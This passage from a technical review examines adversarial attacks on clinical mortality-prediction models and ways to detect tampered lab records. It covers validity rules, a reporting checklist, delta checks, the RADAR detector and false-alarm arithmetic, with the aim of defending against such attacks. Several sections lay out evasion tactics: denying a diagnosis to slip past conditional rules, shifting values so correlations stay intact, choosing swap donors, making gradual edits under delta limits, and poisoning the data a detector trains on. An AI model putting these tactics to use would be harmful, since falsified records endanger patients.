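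TabTransformer benefited most clearly. The valid success rate fell by more than half, and the model's ordinary accuracy dropped by less than two percentage points. RLN improved a little, and VIME hardly changed.

TabNet's improvement is an illusion, because after adversarial training it predicted death for nearly everyone. It caught 98.4% of the deaths but correctly identified fewer than 2% of the survivors. A test that attacks only the records of patients who died gives a higher score to a model that raises more false alarms. A model that predicts death for every patient would have 100% robust accuracy on such a test, because no attack could make it miss a death.

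In the benchmark, Simonetto and colleagues tried both adversarial training and adding artificial patients to the training data. Of the 70 networks they trained on the intensive-care records, 14 predicted death for all or nearly all patients, and one predicted survival for everyone. They left such cases out of their main comparisons and listed them in an appendix.

STG, by contrast, predicted fewer deaths after adversarial training, which raised its overall accuracy because most patients survive. Its ability to rank patients by risk barely changed, so the training seems mostly to have made it less likely to predict death. The scores of patients who died may then have been closer to the threshold, making those predictions easier for an attack to change. To compare models fairly, a tester should adjust each model's threshold so that all the models catch the same share of deaths before the attack.

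The published figures for STG also conflict. In the study that introduced CAA, the network with ordinary training still predicted 63.8% of deaths after the attack, but the benchmark lists 50.3%. The valid success rate is 18% using the first figure and 35% using the second, so adversarial training appears harmful with the first and helpful with the second. The benchmark also lists 50.3% for VIME, so a copying error is possible.

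In the benchmark, an attack that ignored the relations had no valid successes against the adversarially trained STG, while one that respected them succeeded 28% of the time. Simonetto and colleagues reasonably conclude that an unconstrained attack is not enough to assess a tabular model.

None of these experiments covers tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables. Some of these models classify a new patient by reading labelled example records. The choice of examples could affect the valid success rate, so a tester should keep them fixed during an evasion test and repeat the test with several sets. Altering the examples would be a different attack. If a foundation model for health records reads a patient's history in order, the list of relations should also cover timing, such as the rule that a discharge can't come before its admission.

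### Rules that real patients break

The 2025 study of attacks on medical questionnaire systems checks altered answers against a set of medical rules. The aim is sensible, but the validity check has problems that would distort any success rate based on it.

Suppose a check requires patients with diabetes to have high glucose, but 40 of 100 such patients don't because their treatment works. If an attack changed only those 40 patients' answers about smoking, the check would still reject the altered records, and the tester would undercount the attack's successes.

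The rule is also easy to avoid because it applies only to people who report diabetes. An attacker can change that answer to "no" and then enter any glucose level. Any "if A, then B" rule can be avoided this way when the attacker controls A. For an attacker who wants a patient to look healthier, denying the disease may be the most useful change anyway.

The study also requires the correlation between two features to stay near its expected value. A single patient has no correlation coefficient, and applying the condition to a whole group of altered records doesn't solve the problem. For standardised features, the correlation is the average of the products of each patient's two values:

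r = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ n

Suppose standardized creatinine and urea have a correlation of 0.9 across 1,000 patients. An attacker changes one patient's values from (1.5, 1.5) to (1.5, −1.5), which has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 45. The product of the two values falls from 2.25 to −2.25, which lowers the correlation by only about 0.0045. If the condition allows the correlation to move by 0.05, the attacker could change about 11 patients this way without being noticed.

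An attacker could even alter every record without changing the correlation. Lowering every patient's urea by three standard deviations leaves the correlation at exactly 0.9, because a shift that is the same for all patients doesn't affect it. But a patient who was average on both tests would now have a squared distance of about 47.

Genuine records can also fail the condition. Suppose the tester attacks only the records of patients with kidney disease, whose creatinine varies 40% as much as it does in the full group. Even if urea depends on creatinine in the same way, the correlation between the two among these patients is about 0.64. Their records would therefore fail the condition as a group before the attack began.

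Mahalanobis distance is a better check for a single patient. Both this distance and rules with known exceptions can help show that a record is unusual, but they shouldn't be used to decide whether it is valid.

### A reporting checklist

The right-hand column fills in the checklist for the 1,000-patient example, with further invented details where necessary.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| The model's ordinary performance for each outcome, and the threshold | At a threshold of 0.10, the model catches 80% of deaths and clears 80% of survivors |
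| Which records the tester attacked | 1,000 of 1,250 test patients, after excluding 250 that the model misclassified; 80 died |
| Features removed or filled in beforehand | No correlated features removed; software filled in 6% of lab values, and the tester recalculated the derived features |
| What the attacker knows and can change | Full access to the model; can change 30 lab values but not age, sex or diagnoses |
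| Every relation, with its tolerance and known gaps | 24 relations, including MCHC within 5 g/L; no relations between drugs and diagnoses |
| Original records that break a relation | 12 further patients, excluded before the attack |
| The size limit, in a form that clinicians can judge | No lab value moves by more than one standard deviation; for haemoglobin, 20 g/L |
| Success before and after checking the relations, as counts | Unrestricted attack: 900 flipped, 120 valid; constrained attack: 350 flipped, all valid |
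| Patients for whom at least one attack produced a valid success | 390 of 1,000 (39%) |
| Valid success rate for each outcome | Constrained attack: 70 of 80 deaths (87.5%); 280 of 920 survivors (30.4%) |
| Number of features changed, with recalculated ones counted separately | Median of 3 changed directly and 2 recalculated |
| How unusual the valid records are | 290 of the 350 fall within the 99% cutoff for real patients with the same outcome |
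| Whether the original outcome still fits | Two clinicians reviewed 50 successes without seeing the predictions and judged that it no longer fitted 8 |
| Search effort | Five random starts; doubling the iterations added 4 successes; the attack also broke a deliberately fragile model |
| The effect of any defence | Results before and after adversarial training, with thresholds set to catch the same share of deaths |

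## Using correlation checks to detect manipulated records

Hospitals already look for results that do not fit together, because honest mistakes are common. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 4.32 of every 1,000 blood samples come from someone other than the patient on the label, and that laboratories notice only 1.15 of them. The methods used to find these mistakes can also detect some tampering.

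### What laboratories already check

A plausibility limit rejects any value outside a fixed range. Blood counts that Sürmeli and colleagues collected at a German hospital show why that range is hard to choose. A typical MCHC is 33 g/dL, but the highest recorded was 152.1 g/dL, which is impossible because a decilitre of red cells weighs only about 110 g. The highest white-cell count was about 70 times the median, but a patient with leukaemia could have such a count, so a strict limit might reject a real result.

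A delta check compares a result with the same patient's previous one. According to *Application and optimization of reference change values for Delta Checks*, the idea dates from 1974, and its original purpose was to find misidentified samples. The Croatian recommendations in *Post-analytical laboratory work* compare the percentage change with a "reference change value", for which the usual formula is

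2.77 × √(CVₐ² + CVᵢ²)

where CVₐ is the imprecision of the test and CVᵢ is the normal variation within one person, both as percentages. If these are 2% and 5%, the limit is about 15%. The recommendations warn that a larger change may be real, or may come from a problem such as a sample mix-up or contamination with intravenous fluid.

Most delta checks consider one test at a time. Suppose the trauma patient's haemoglobin was 98 g/L both yesterday and today, and someone changes today's result to 90. A delta check with a 15% limit would accept this 8% fall. But dividing 90 by the haematocrit of 0.309 gives an MCHC of 291 g/L, while the record still contains 317, so the formula exposes the edit. Some versions of the delta check combine several tests, but laboratories rarely use them because they burden the computer system.

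Running many separate checks also produces many alarms. *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory* (Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro, 2021) reports the 5th and 95th percentiles of the changes between consecutive results for 19 blood tests. Using these as limits would flag about 10% of ordinary changes in each test. If the tests varied independently, 86% of patients with all 19 results would trigger at least one alarm. Correlations between the tests would reduce that figure but still leave far too many alarms to investigate them all.

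Sürmeli and colleagues trained a random forest to detect blood from the wrong patient, using the differences between two consecutive blood counts taken no more than 30 days apart. To simulate mix-ups, they swapped the later samples of patients on the same ward on the same day until about half of the pairs were wrong. The model detected 93.2% of the swaps (its sensitivity), and the reported results imply that it correctly cleared about 94% of the genuine pairs (its specificity).

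Mean red-cell volume was especially useful because it varies little within one person but differs between people. MCHC contributed almost nothing, which is unsurprising because all the values in a swapped sample come from one real person.

The model would be much less reliable in practice, where few samples are swapped. If 0.5% of samples were swapped and the threshold were set to detect 80% of swaps, only about 17% of the model's alarms would be correct. Sürmeli and colleagues accept that this may not be good enough for routine use. About 32% of the samples had no earlier sample within a month to compare with. The study excluded samples taken within 90 days after a transfusion, so its results may not apply to many of the sickest patients.

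### Why deliberate changes are harder to find

An accidental mix-up involves a more or less random patient, but someone who swaps samples deliberately can choose whose blood to use. Suppose a detector misses 7% of random swaps, mainly because the two patients have similar blood. If an attacker could choose from 50 people with the desired result, and each had an independent 7% chance of escaping detection, there would be a 97% chance that at least one would escape. The detector's success rate on accidental swaps would therefore be a very poor guide to how well it catches deliberate ones.

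Someone who edits the record can also make a much smaller change than a swap would. *Machine Learning for Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control (PBRTQC)* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted some glucose results by 3.89 mmol/L and some HbA1c results by 1.0%. HbA1c reflects average glucose over roughly three months, so the two tests should broadly agree. Given one altered and one unaltered case, a model of the relation between the two tests scored the altered case higher 79% of the time. Laboratory experts reached at most 73%. *Clinlabomics* reports 97% for a model that detects whole swapped samples from routine chemistry tests. The data were different, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a swap should be easier to detect because it changes nearly every result.

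An attacker might also make a large change gradually. A delta check with a 15% limit would accept two successive rises of 14%, which together raise the value by about 30%.

### RADAR

RADAR, published in 2020, is a detector for attacks on models that read a patient's measurements over time. Its developers used the MIMIC-III records that Sun and colleagues had prepared. They trained an autoencoder on unaltered records, so that it would learn how the measurements vary together and how each one changes over time. The autoencoder rebuilds each new record, and RADAR calculates three scores:

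- the distance between the record and the rebuilt version;
- how much the mortality model's output differs between the two versions;
- how uncertain the mortality model is about the rebuilt version.

RADAR flags the record if any score exceeds its threshold. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the prediction, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each outcome. It is 0.69 when the model considers death and survival equally likely, and 0.06 when it gives one of them a 99% probability.

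In the developers' tests, RADAR detected more than 90% of the attacked records, and it found larger changes more easily. But most detections came from the uncertainty score, which does not directly measure whether the values fit together. An unaltered record from a patient with a borderline risk of death could easily have a high score too.

RADAR's developers chose thresholds that let 95% of unaltered records pass. If this applies to each score separately, as their method suggests, RADAR could flag from 5% to 15% of unaltered records, depending on how much the records flagged by the three scores overlap.

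RADAR's developers also designed a stronger attack by adding a term meant to make the altered records follow the same distribution as genuine ones. The term uses an identity matrix instead of the covariance matrix, so it depends only on the Euclidean distance from the original record and ignores correlations. The 90% is therefore weak evidence that RADAR would detect an attack that preserves correlations. Razmi, Lou and colleagues also found, in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, that RADAR failed to detect attacks that distort the model's explanation but leave its prediction unchanged.

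### Explanation-based detection

An attack may change how the model reaches its prediction more noticeably than it changes the record. The SHAP method divides a prediction among the features according to how much each contributed. For a linear model with standardised features, the simplest version multiplies each value by its weight.

The earlier model has weights of 3 for creatinine and −2 for urea. For a patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average on both, creatinine contributes 4.5 and urea contributes −3. If an attacker lowers urea to 1.5 standard deviations below average, its contribution becomes +3. Patients with high creatinine usually have high urea, so large positive contributions from both are very unusual. But the detector has to check the two contributions together, because +3 is ordinary for urea alone.

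Watson and Al Moubayed, in *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, trained a small neural network to distinguish genuine from attacked records using their SHAP values. The attack had reduced the accuracy of a mortality model on MIMIC-III from 81% to 43%, and of a hypertension model on another dataset, Henan-Renmin, from 73% to 44%. The detector's accuracy was 77% on MIMIC-III and 81% on Henan-Renmin. Accuracy alone does not show how many of the errors were missed attacks and how many were false alarms.

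This detector was trained on examples of the attack it had to find, so it might do worse against a different one. Watson and Al Moubayed also trained autoencoders to reproduce the SHAP values of genuine records only. These detected an unfamiliar attack on chest X-rays, but that is limited evidence that they would work on lab values, because the pixels in an X-ray are related to each other very differently from the results of a blood test.

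### Class-specific anomaly detection

Itzhakev and colleagues train a separate detector for each outcome. If the mortality model predicts that a patient will survive, the software compares the record with those of patients who actually survived. An altered record may still resemble those of patients who died, but look unusual among those of survivors.

One record described earlier, for example, had a D² of 2.9 compared with patients who died but 20 compared with survivors. If an attack changes that patient's prediction to survival, the class-specific detector will flag the record. A single detector for all patients might also flag it. If 92% of patients survive, the record's D² compared with all patients is about 13.5, still well above the cutoff of 9.2.

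Itzhakev and colleagues tried both an autoencoder and an isolation forest, with thresholds that flagged 3.1% of genuine intensive-care records in the survivor class and 3.6% in the death class. The isolation forest performed better overall, but its results depended heavily on the attack:

| Attack | Flagged by the isolation forest |
|---|---|
| Boundary | 95–97% |
| HopSkipJump | 20–30% |
| Transfer, random features | 50–65% |
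| Transfer, important features | Under 30% |

HopSkipJump fooled the models almost as often as the boundary attack but usually escaped detection.

Itzhakev and colleagues used SHAP values to compare class-specific and pooled detection directly. For each feature, they recorded the lowest and highest SHAP values among genuine records, and flagged an altered record if any of its values fell outside the range for that feature. On the intensive-care data, class-specific ranges caught between 0% and 29% of successful attacks, depending on the attack and model, while pooled ranges caught between 0% and 8.4%.

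This doesn't show that the class-specific method is better at telling attacked records from genuine ones. The range for one class can't be wider than the range for both classes together, so the method has to flag at least as many attacked records and at least as many genuine ones. The comparison doesn't adjust for these false alarms; a fair one would set both methods to the same false-alarm rate. On the other two datasets, some class-specific rates are lower than the pooled ones, which should be impossible under these definitions if both cover the same records.

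### The false-alarm problem

Suppose 1 record in 10,000 is manipulated, and a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among a million records, 100 are manipulated and the detector finds 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 genuine records, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct.

In general, if p is the share of records that someone has manipulated, the share of correct alarms is

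p × sensitivity ÷ [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

Raising the sensitivity from 95% to 100% barely helps, because it adds only five correct alarms. The specificity would have to be about 99.99% for half of the alarms to be correct.

The table applies the same calculation to the published detectors, still assuming 1 manipulated record in 10,000. The figures are rough, partly because the studies changed the records in different ways.

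| Detector | Sensitivity | False alarms among genuine records | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 95% | 1% | 1 in 110 |
| Sürmeli and colleagues, swapped samples | 80% | 1.9%, implied by the reported figures | 1 in 240 |
| Itzhakev and colleagues, boundary attack | 96% | 3.1% | 1 in 320 |
| Itzhakev and colleagues, HopSkipJump | 25% | 3.1% | 1 in 1,200 |
| RADAR | 90% | 5% to 15% | 1 in 560 to 1 in 1,700 |
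| Watson and Al Moubayed, MIMIC-III | 77%, if both kinds of error are equally common | 23%, on the same assumption | 1 in 3,000 |

Studies often hide this problem by testing on equal numbers of genuine and attacked records. *ROAST* (2026), which trains detectors for attacks on patient time series, uses such a mixture and configures its detectors for that proportion. It uses the same setting for comparison detectors trained only on genuine records, which would typically make a detector classify around half of those training records as abnormal. This may be acceptable for comparing training methods, but a hospital would need a very different threshold.

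A second check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's. In the million-record example, another detector with the same sensitivity and specificity would confirm about 90 of the 95 correct alarms and only about 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But the errors are unlikely to be independent for very sick patients. Their illness can disturb several relations at once, so two correlation checks may well flag the same people.

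A detector may therefore raise false alarms mostly about the patients who most need an accurate prediction. In the earlier example, a 99% cutoff flagged 7.5% of the patients who died but only 0.4% of the survivors. If the software withheld every flagged prediction, it would withhold predictions almost 20 times as often for the patients who died. If staff got used to overriding alarms for very sick patients, they could easily overlook a manipulated record among them.

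Setting a separate threshold for each predicted outcome only partly helps. When the model wrongly predicts that a dying patient will survive, the detector compares that patient with survivors and may raise an alarm even though nobody has altered the record. This false alarm about tampering is still a useful warning that the prediction may be wrong.

### Attackers who adapt to the check

In the earlier test on 1,000 patients, 290 of the constrained attack's 350 successes were within the 99% cutoff for real patients with the same outcome, so a check using that cutoff would miss them. A hospital that could apply exactly this cutoff would catch the other 60, leaving a success rate of 29%. In practice, the hospital would not yet know the true outcome and would have to use the predicted one, so the success rate could be higher or lower.

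That attack did not try to stay within the detector's cutoff. An attacker who knew about the detector could include its score in the search and would probably succeed more often. A tester should therefore attack the model and the detector together, and count a success only if the prediction is wrong and the detector doesn't flag the record. Repeating the test with an attacker who doesn't know the detector's rules will show how much the protection depends on keeping those rules secret.

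An attacker who can alter the training data may also be able to change what the detector treats as normal. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) used each measurement's own covariance over time to shape poisoned training records. They argued that these records would be hard to notice, citing visual comparisons and the models' unchanged accuracy. In *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) instead manipulated which values were missing. A check on the recorded numbers alone could overlook this.

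A detector that regularly retrains on new records could gradually learn to accept manipulated ones. To reduce this risk, hospitals should keep a protected set of reference records, use it to set cutoffs, and test any proposed update to the detector against it.

### Dropping redundant tests or keeping them as cross-checks

If two tests carry nearly the same information, a model builder may want to drop one. This makes the model simpler and prevents it from learning large opposite weights for the two tests. But if the dropped test is also removed from the data, the builder can no longer compare the two results to detect tampering.

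Suppose a patient has average levels of creatinine and urea, which have a correlation of 0.9. If the detector checks only creatinine and flags 1% of genuine patients, an attacker can move creatinine by up to 2.58 standard deviations without triggering an alarm. If the detector also checks urea and keeps the same false-alarm rate, the limit falls to 1.32 standard deviations, provided the attacker leaves urea unchanged.

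The joint check helps only when the tests are strongly correlated. At the correlation of 0.34 reported in newborns, it would allow creatinine to move by 2.85 standard deviations, more than the check on creatinine alone allows. The joint check is stricter for this patient only if the correlation is above about 0.53.

Researchers often remove highly correlated features from a dataset before anyone trains a detector, as Itzhakev and colleagues did, and this discards the best cross-checks. A hospital can leave a redundant test out of its prediction model and still give the results to the detector.

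MCHC is easy to leave out of the model, which can usually do without it if haemoglobin and haematocrit are already included. Although MCHC was nearly useless for finding swapped blood, it can immediately reveal an edit to haemoglobin alone. Dropping urea is harder to justify if it improves predictions, as it did in the earlier theoretical example. The builder could keep urea in both systems and limit how strongly the model responds when the two tests disagree.

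A cross-check is most useful when the attacker cannot change both values. An MCHC that the software recalculates after an edit will match the false haemoglobin, so the hospital should also keep the analyser's original MCHC. A result from another machine or an earlier visit may also help, but only if the person who can edit the current record cannot edit that result. If a value needed for a cross-check is missing, the software should report that it could not run the check, because an attacker might have deleted the value. Missing tests are common, so a missing value alone should not count as evidence of tampering.

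### What to do with a flagged record

The first step is to compare the flagged record with the original results in the analyser or laboratory system, which software can do automatically. If they differ, the hospital should restore the original values, run the prediction again and find out who or what changed the record. If they match, someone may still have tampered with the sample or the instrument, but an accidental error or an unusual patient is much more likely. At the estimated rate of sample mix-ups, a million samples would include about 4,320 from the wrong patient, compared with 100 manipulated records in the earlier example.

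Sürmeli and colleagues discuss several ways to investigate a suspected mix-up, each with a weakness:

- The treating doctor may be able to explain the change, although a subtle mix-up can also look medically reasonable.
- Other tests may reveal a mismatch, unless they came from a different tube that carried the right label.
- Blood-group testing can prove that two samples came from different people, but many patients share a blood group.
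- A new sample allows another comparison, but the patient's condition may have changed in the meantime.

A laboratory cannot do all this for thousands of alarms. Sürmeli and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation that tested the blood groups of only the five most suspicious samples each week. A hospital could rank its alarms in the same way, while still checking every impossible combination. It should also investigate a small random sample of records that did not trigger an alarm, to estimate how many problems the detector misses.

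While staff investigate, the software should show which values disagree and mark the prediction as unreliable. An alarm about an improbable combination should never delay treatment. For an impossible combination, it is safer to withhold the prediction and ask a clinician to assess the patient.

RADAR instead reverses the prediction for every flagged record. Its developers report that this did not reduce accuracy on unaltered records and sometimes improved it, so at least half of the predictions it reversed on those records must already have been wrong. This supports treating an alarm as a warning that the prediction may be wrong, but it is weak support for reversing the prediction automatically. If only 1 record in 10,000 is manipulated, almost every reversal will affect an unaltered record, and up to half of those reversals could replace a correct prediction with a wrong one.
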